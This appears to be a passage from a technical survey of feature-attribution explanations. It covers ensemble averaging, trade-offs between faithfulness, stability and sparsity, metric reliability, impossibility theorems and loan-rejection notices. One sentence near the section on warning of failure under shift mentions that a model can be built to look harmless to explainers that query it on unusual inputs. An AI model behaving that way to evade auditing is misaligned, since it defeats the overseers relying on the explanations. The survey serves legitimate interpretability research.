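To obtain a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues train M models with different seeds and average each feature's importance over them, a method they call DASH. The deployed model stays the same. In one test on artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups to below 1%. In another, the rate fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, the flip rate was still 30% with 25 models.

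The number of models needed depends on how far apart two features are. Let Δ be the difference between their average importances, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To keep the flip rate at 5% or less,

M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M must be about 120. The paper reports no flips with 50 models, but this is probably an artefact, because only 50 models were available and every average of 50 therefore used the same models. Under the normal approximation behind the formula, the flip rate with 50 models should be about 14%.

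If two features are equally important, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Their averages will still differ slightly by chance, and that difference will decide their order. The proof that DASH produces ties assumes a balanced ensemble, in which each feature dominates in equally many models. This is impossible with two features and 25 models, because 25 is odd. In practice the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test that gives two features the same rank if their average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors, so much of the stability comes from leaving close pairs unranked.

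### What the theorem leaves open

"Faithful" in the theorem means that a ranking agrees with a model's own attribution scores, whether or not those scores describe the model correctly. The theorem would also hold for scores drawn at random, since two random draws can rank features in opposite orders. It still allows each model to have its own accurate ranking, and if two models use the features differently, their rankings should differ.

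Whether explanations should be stable across models depends on the question being asked, as it did for intervals around an attribution. Caraker and colleagues designed DASH to show what models of a given kind generally learn from the data. That suits a medical researcher looking for predictors of a disease, but not an auditor examining one deployed model.

Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed features. At x = (1, 1), with reference means of zero, SHAP gives these scores:

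| Removal | Model x₁ | Model x₂ | Distance between the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Conditional | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.14 |

The ranking reverses in both rows, so the theorem applies to both, but the scores barely change under conditional removal. The drawback is that conditional removal gives each model's unused feature almost half the credit. Caraker and colleagues argue that the impossibility still holds for conditional SHAP when two features have equal effects, which is true of rankings. Their experiments provide little evidence about the scores, because they used a mode of the SHAP software that, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, does not exactly implement conditional attribution.

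### Sparse but arbitrary

In the earlier example, where the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and ρ = 0.98, the extreme models 2x₁ and 2x₂ each add only 0.04 to the mean squared error. If the reference means are zero and there is a third feature that neither model uses, the models' attributions at (1, 1, 1) are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Both are as sparse as possible, with a Gini index of 0.67, but which feature gets the credit depends on which model training happens to produce. Averaging the two attributions gives (1, 1, 0), which removes that dependence but is less sparse, with a Gini index of 0.33.

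Averaging also makes each explanation less faithful to the model it describes. Sengupta and colleagues prove that replacing two scores with any single value between them changes at least one of them by at least half their difference. Here the scores differ by 2, so averaging changes each by 1.

Reporting the correlated features as one group avoids the choice. The group {x₁, x₂} has a total score of 2 in both models, and setting both features to zero lowers each model's output by exactly 2. The explanation is then faithful, stable and sparse, but it does not show which feature in the group the model uses. Caraker and colleagues recommend this kind of report, in which a lender would name income and debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons for a rejection.

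The missing detail matters when a shift breaks the correlation. If x₁ and x₂ become independent, the extra error of each extreme model rises from 0.04 to 2. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first model outputs 2 and the second outputs −2, so their group scores now differ. The averaged attribution, (1, −1, 0), sums to zero and describes neither model. If the lender has deployed 2x₁, the sparse attribution (2, 0, 0) shows why the output is 2.

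A sparse explanation helps in this way only if it identifies the feature that the deployed model uses. Lakkaraju and colleagues' surrogate did not, because it relied on the wrong one of two identical features.

Disagreement between retrained models can give a warning before the shift happens. If some models rely on x₁ and others on x₂, the training data do not determine which feature to use, and the models' predictions may diverge when the two features stop moving together. The average attribution across models, reported alone, hides this disagreement. For people debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's own SHAP scores next to the average and noting which rankings are unstable.

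### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by training a different model. Chalasani and colleagues studied adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an adversary has altered to increase its error. Consider a one-layer classifier with weights w and an adversary who may change every feature by up to ε. The worst alteration lowers the score of the correct class by

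ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The training must overcome this loss, so it acts much like an L1 penalty and pushes the weights of weak features towards zero. The Integrated Gradients scores of those features shrink with them, which makes the attributions sparser. The same expression is also the largest total change that the adversary can cause in the contributions wᵢxᵢ, so reducing it makes the attributions more stable. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for one-layer networks, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty for unstable Integrated Gradients scores.

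In experiments with deep networks, the attributions became sparser while the networks lost little accuracy on ordinary images. The attributions did not have to become less faithful, because the networks themselves had become simpler to describe.

This result concerns stability under small changes to the input and does not determine which of two identical features a retrained model will use. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum, so this adversary lowers the score equally for both. An adversary limited to a Euclidean distance of ε would lower the score by ε times the length of w, which is 2 for (2, 0) and 1.41 for (1, 1). Training against that adversary favours (1, 1), which every retrained model would share but which is less sparse. For duplicated features, sparsity therefore supports stability under input changes but competes with stability across retraining.

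A model can have mostly stable explanations without being smooth everywhere. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) allows a fraction of the inputs to violate the smoothness condition and works out how masking features can change that fraction. Smoothness may still reduce accuracy if the outcome depends on a threshold, such as a legal age limit, because a smoothed model would treat people just below and just above the limit too similarly.

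Smooth models can also be too complicated for a short explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a lower bound on the error of simple explanations for Lipschitz functions, and this bound depends exponentially on the number of features. For example, an explanation could divide the input space into cells and give one value for each. If the cells have sides of 0.1, a single feature between 0 and 1 needs 10 cells, and ten such features need 10 billion. But the bound concerns the worst case for explanations of a whole function, and some Lipschitz functions, such as 2x₁ + x₂, have short exact descriptions.

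### Choosing the mix explicitly

When the model is fixed, an analyst can at least make the compromise deliberately. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, choose the attributions E for a set of inputs by minimising a weighted sum of losses. Leaving out a term that makes similar features receive similar scores, it is

λ_F Σₙ‖Eₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² + λ_R Σₙ,ₘ Sₙₘ‖Eₙ − Eₘ‖² + λ_C Σₙ‖Eₙ‖₁

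The first term measures faithfulness as closeness to the gradient. The second penalises differences between the attributions of inputs n and m, weighted by the inputs' similarity Sₙₘ. The third penalises large scores and so encourages sparsity.

Two inputs, one on each side of the bend in max(0, x), show how the weights work. Their gradients are 0 and 1. Without the sparsity term, and with S = 1 and equal weights for faithfulness and stability, the best attributions are 0.4 and 0.6. As the weight on stability grows, both approach ½. At every setting the error is (1 − d)/2, where d is the difference between the two attributions. This is the smallest error that the earlier bound allows for a small step.

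If the stability term is left out and the gradient is (2, 1, 0), equal weights on faithfulness and sparsity lower each non-zero score by ½ and give (1.5, 0.5, 0). Doubling the weight on sparsity gives (1, 0, 0), which is sparse but omits one feature that the model uses and halves the score of the other.

Tadesse and colleagues say that an explanation cannot maximise all their properties at once unless the function is linear. With this sparsity loss, the limit applies even to linear functions. For example, the exact gradient (2, 1, 0) has a sparsity loss of 3, and only an attribution of all zeros reaches the minimum.

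Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad and LIME on a range of mathematical functions. Widening the neighbourhood that SmoothGrad averages over is meant to improve stability at the expense of faithfulness, but it can reduce faithfulness without improving stability. They credit Tan and Tian (2023) with showing that the balance is sensitive to this width. For x³, the gradient is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ². Every attribution rises by the same amount, so faithfulness falls while the differences between inputs stay the same. For eˣ, the averaging multiplies the gradient by e^(σ²/2), or 1.65 when σ = 1, which increases both the error and the differences between inputs. Tadesse and colleagues observed both effects in their experiments. Their own method did better than the alternatives, which is unsurprising because they judged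 all the methods by the losses it minimises.

How much weight to give faithfulness, stability and sparsity depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with stable ones when reasoning about what the model would do in new cases.

The stability term compares different inputs to one model, so it does not address disagreement between retrained models. The same formula could address it if n and m stood for models instead. Equal weights on faithfulness and stability would then turn the attributions (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), which keep each model's order but shrink the gap. As the weight on stability grows, both would approach (1, 1), the average that DASH reports.

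## What the scores show about an explanation's reliability

People need more evidence than a good faithfulness score to conclude that an explanation describes the model correctly, that it shows how the model will respond to new inputs, or that it will reveal a problem before the model fails on shifted data. All three conclusions are nevertheless drawn from such scores.

### Do the metrics agree?

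Nobody knows the true attribution for a deep network's prediction, so researchers cannot check a faithfulness metric against it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) instead borrowed a check from psychology, where a test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability does not guarantee validity.

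One study trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used the dataset's 10,000 test images to score four attribution methods and an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Two of the metrics remove pixels in order of their scores and average the fall in the predicted class's probability. One removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger fall is better, and the other removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, so a smaller fall is better. A third metric removes pixels one at a time and correlates each fall in probability with the pixel's score.

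The edge detector ranked first when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. Edge maps give low scores to large blocks of uniform colour, and painting over such a block with the average colour removes little information. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked last on this test but first when the highest-scoring pixels were replaced with the average colour. SHAP ranked first when those pixels were replaced with random colours instead.

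Negative scores explain part of the reversal. SHAP and the gradient method give some pixels negative scores, and the lowest-first test removes those pixels first. Removing them should raise the probability of the predicted class, but for 59% of the images that probability was already above 0.99 and could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less, both methods beat random removal.

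Across images, the single-pixel metric correlated with the highest-first metric at 0.34 for the plain gradient and 0.00 for SHAP. The two removal orders correlated at 0.77 for SHAP, but this is not agreement, because a large fall is good in one order and bad in the other, and Tomsett and colleagues do not mention reversing the sign. The correlation may arise because some images are easy to disrupt whichever pixels are removed. Subtracting a random baseline for each image would reduce this effect.

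Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to test whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value they found was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same test. But even a perfect metric will have a low alpha if different methods really are best on different images, and a poor metric will have an alpha of 1 if it always ranks the edge detector first and the other methods in a fixed order.

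All these results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Tests with known answers

Consistency is therefore not enough to solve the meta-evaluation problem that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Metrics can also be tested on cases where the right answer is known. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues compared metrics in 2022 by how often each gave a faithful explanation a better score than a random one. F-Fidelity's test with added noise follows the same idea.

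Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks in 2018 that test attribution methods rather than metrics. As Sarpong and Commey describe them, one replaces the model's weights with random values, and the other trains a model on shuffled labels. The attributions should change in both cases because the model has changed. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which alters the rules for passing gradients back through the network, failed both.

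A method meant to explain the model must pass the weight-randomization test, but passing proves little. A faulty method might swap the first two coefficients of a linear model, reporting (1, 2, 0) for 2x₁ + x₂. Its output changes whenever those coefficients change, so it passes, but it ranks the wrong feature first. A sound method can also appear to change too little. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the black background of a handwritten digit a score of zero whatever the weights are, so most of the map stays the same when the weights are randomized.

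Researchers can also test an attribution method by planting features for the model to rely on. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that adds words to the training texts as shortcuts to the label, verifies that the trained model uses them, and then checks whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. The verification is needed because a model may not treat planted features as intended. In the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to test ROAR, the model used features that they had planted as uninformative. But even a verified shortcut is easy to detect, and a method that finds one strong cue may miss several weak ones that overlap.

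### From a faithful score to the model's behaviour nearby

A rejected applicant may want to know something that even a faithful attribution may not show, such as whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot in general be used to answer such questions.

In their set-up, a user sees the attribution and has to decide between two ways the model might behave as feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. For example, the output might rise or fall. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user correctly accepts it. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. The theorem states that

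specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves a sum of 1. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The attribution method satisfies efficiency and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.
2. The reference distribution R includes values of feature j that are more than δ away from its current value.
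3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

The proof constructs two models that the user cannot tell apart:

1. Let one model have the first behaviour near the input and the other have the second, and let both depend on feature j alone.
2. Efficiency and linearity then fix the feature's score at f(x) minus the average of f over R.
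3. Bend each model outside the δ range until the two scores are equal. The behaviour near the input does not change.
4. The user sees the same attribution for both models, so the probability p of accepting the second behaviour is the same for both. Sensitivity is at most p and specificity at most 1 − p.

For example, suppose the input is x = 0 and the baseline is x = 2. One model outputs x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that. A second outputs the negative of the first, and a third always outputs 0. All three output 0 at both the input and the baseline, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the feature a score of 0 for every model. Yet when x rises slightly from 0, the first model's output rises, the second's falls and the third's stays the same.

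Replacing the feature with its baseline leaves the output unchanged, as the score of 0 implies, so the score's infidelity under that replacement is zero. The user's mistake is to read the score as a measure of how the output responds to small changes in the feature.

The plain gradient is 1, −1 and 0 for the three models, so it does distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the steps are small enough. The gradient can fail for larger steps. In the first model, a gradient of 1 suggests an output of 2 at x = 2, but the actual output is 0.

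These failures can occur without specially constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain them at x = 1. They state that if the average of xⁿ under R is between ½ and 1, the sign of the score will not match the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of models. The result also needs a condition on the mean of R, which they omit. With n = 2, the share is about 30% if the mean of R is 0, but only about 2% if every reference value is 0.8.

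### Testing the theorem on trained networks

Trained networks might have enough structure that the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in 2022 with five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising or lowering it gave the higher average output. They then tried to predict that direction from whether the feature's score was above a threshold. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost all the tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

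This experiment is weaker support for the theorem than it seems. In a linear model, feature i's SHAP score is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's reference mean, so the score and the weight have opposite signs whenever the feature is below that mean. For a symmetric feature, this happens on half of all inputs, so the score's sign would predict the weight's sign no better than chance, even though dividing the score by xᵢ − mᵢ recovers the weight exactly. Part of the poor result may therefore come from the test's use of the score's sign. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline at each feature's minimum than with one at its mean, which fits this explanation because feature values are then never below the baseline.

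### How much the user already knows about the model

The theorem requires a rich model class. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that failure on complex functions is less surprising than its own impossibility result, which covers simple functions with one group of correlated features. But the models in the example above are also simple, with at most two straight pieces, and the theorem requires only that the user cannot rule out such models in advance.

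In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) represent a user's prior knowledge as the class of models the user considers possible. Knowing the prediction f(x) rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is a positive probability that it excludes some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone would allow.

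| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, independent removal | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Plain gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a bounded gradient | Functions with a bounded gradient that changes at a limited rate |

The SHAP scores at x depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. In a tree of unlimited depth, each sampled input can have its own tiny leaf that contains none of these points, so the tree can produce any outputs on the sample without changing the scores. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so the sampled inputs can't all have their own leaves once the sample is large enough.

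SHAP remains uninformative even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, where each score is exactly the feature's own contribution minus that contribution's average. An explanation can therefore be entirely correct about one input without implying anything about other inputs.

The labels "informative" and "uninformative" don't translate directly into practice. A tree of depth 30 can have about a billion leaves, so "informative" may mean very little. "Uninformative" is equally strict, because its definition allows for every possible tree, while training produces only some of them. More usefully, Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that it is stable around x. Evidence of input stability can therefore add to what a user can learn about nearby inputs from a faithful gradient.

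Someone with access to the model can also query it directly to test whether its output is sensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give such a test for models whose output changes by at most L per unit of input. If L is 1, by their formula, five random queries have about a 92% chance of detecting an output change of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05. A similar guarantee for ten features together takes about 20,000 queries. The test also requires a known value of L, which is rarely available for a deep network.

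### Interventions on a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions predict the effects of changes inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-2 Small's activations into 32,768 features, then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a film review's sentiment from these features. They used SHAP to explain the probe's predictions. To measure a feature's effect on GPT-2 itself, they increased the feature's activation and recorded the change in the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

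The table shows rank correlations over 116 features. Importance compares the sizes of the scores and effects, and direction also accounts for their signs. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |

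For the neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated much less with the measured effects, so agreement between methods was poor evidence that they had found the features that matter in GPT-2.

But the result does not show that SHAP misdescribed the probe, because GPT-2 may use the features differently from the probe. The averaging also makes the direction result hard to interpret. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activations in the evaluation and reference samples. Both samples came from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely chance. We would therefore expect a direction correlation near zero even if SHAP were perfect.

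The scores for individual sentences support this reading. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one at a time and compared the effects with the linear probe's SHAP scores. The direction correlation averaged a weak 0.14 for each sentence's own scores and −0.31 for the averaged scores.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made known changes to sentences, either adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's one emotional word. They then measured how well the attributions identified the features whose activation had changed. The area under the curve was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible cause is the SHAP formula, which gives a feature that is now inactive a score of minus its weight times its reference mean. This score is small if the feature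 is rarely active.

### Warning of failure under shift

People can use an attribution to foresee a failure under shift only if it identifies a feature the model relies on and they realise that this feature will stop predicting the label. Faithfulness helps only with identifying the feature. Attributions can be equally faithful for a medical model that relies on a tumour and one that relies on a hospital's watermark, so a person still has to recognise that the watermark is spurious.

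Spurious features are hard to find with attribution methods. The 2022 experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues included a simplified test of this, which used each method to judge whether the output was unusually sensitive to a given feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were again close to chance in almost every case, and no method did well on images. The image results may understate how well the methods work, because the test changed single pixels, whereas a watermark covers many pixels that change together.

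The training data can also be insufficient to determine the right interpretation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model that must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron controls the choice of the masculine form, and it could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". Both interpretations fit every training example, but only the first implies that the model is biased. Sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, would distinguish the two interpretations.

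This also happens in real systems. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which a feature associated with a chatbot's refusals was found on chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Günther and colleagues show mathematically that if two features are always equal in the data, SHAP with independent removal can be uninformative about the model's outputs on that data. The difference between the two features' scores equals the model's average output when only the first feature is kept minus its average output when only the second is kept. Those averages come almost entirely from inputs in which the features differ. The scores can therefore contain some information about how the model will behave once the features are no longer equal, but only as an average over such inputs.

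Developers can also build a model to look harmless to any explainer that queries it on unfamiliar inputs.

High scores on the training distribution P are weak evidence about whether the model will fail after a shift. Before a shift, analysts can test the model on inputs that break the correlations in P. Once they have data from the shifted distribution Q, they can repeat the faithfulness tests on it, but they still need labels to find out whether the model is wrong.

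### Choosing an evaluation for loan rejections

A specific use of explanations can settle some of the choices a general definition of faithfulness leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues consider US lenders, who must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored.

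Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by grouping related features into factors, such as credit history, and comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds of default among the factors, then reports the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval threshold suits this setting. The notice has to explain why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo illustration instead uses a strong profile, with each predictor at its favourable 75th percentile. The official interpretation gives two examples, one comparing the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and the other with all applicants, so the law does not fully settle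 the choice. Neither example, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, specifies the period these applicants should come from, so a lender whose applicants have changed still has to choose one.

How to treat interactions remains open. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. If the notice can name only two reasons, three plausible rules give different answers:

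| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of falls when each is corrected alone | Fall when both are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | **8** | 4 |
| High credit use, missed payments | 5 | 7 | **7** |

The Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so neither appears on the list, even though correcting either one would help the applicant more than correcting any other single factor. An applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check the credit-use figure, even if it were wrong.

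Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each alone also works poorly when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. The last column matches comprehensiveness and suits an applicant who can correct both problems. The law requires the principal reasons but does not specify which of these effects makes a reason principal.

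### What a report of scores must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and its training data, the definition of a feature, the reference, the rule for missing features, the random seeds and the method's known failure modes. It also includes at least one randomisation check, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. It has no item for the test distribution, a random baseline or the variation across retrained models, all of which matter under distribution shift.

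A reader needs at least the following to interpret a score:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Training distribution P | The source and dates of the data behind the model |
| Test distribution Q | The source and dates of the inputs explained, with separate scores for important groups |
| Reference distribution R | The baseline or reference rows, and whether they changed when the data shifted |
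| Removal rule | The replacement values, whether they depend on the remaining features, and whether the model trained on such inputs |
| Explanation size | The number of features removed or kept, or the full curve over several sizes |
| Random baseline | The score of random attributions on the same model and inputs, with masks of the same shape for images |
| Spread over retrainings | The number of models, what differed between them, and the range of scores and rankings |

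Analysts should report the random baseline as a separate number. They should also report separately the variation from retraining with a new seed, on a new sample of rows, and on data from a later period, because these test different things.
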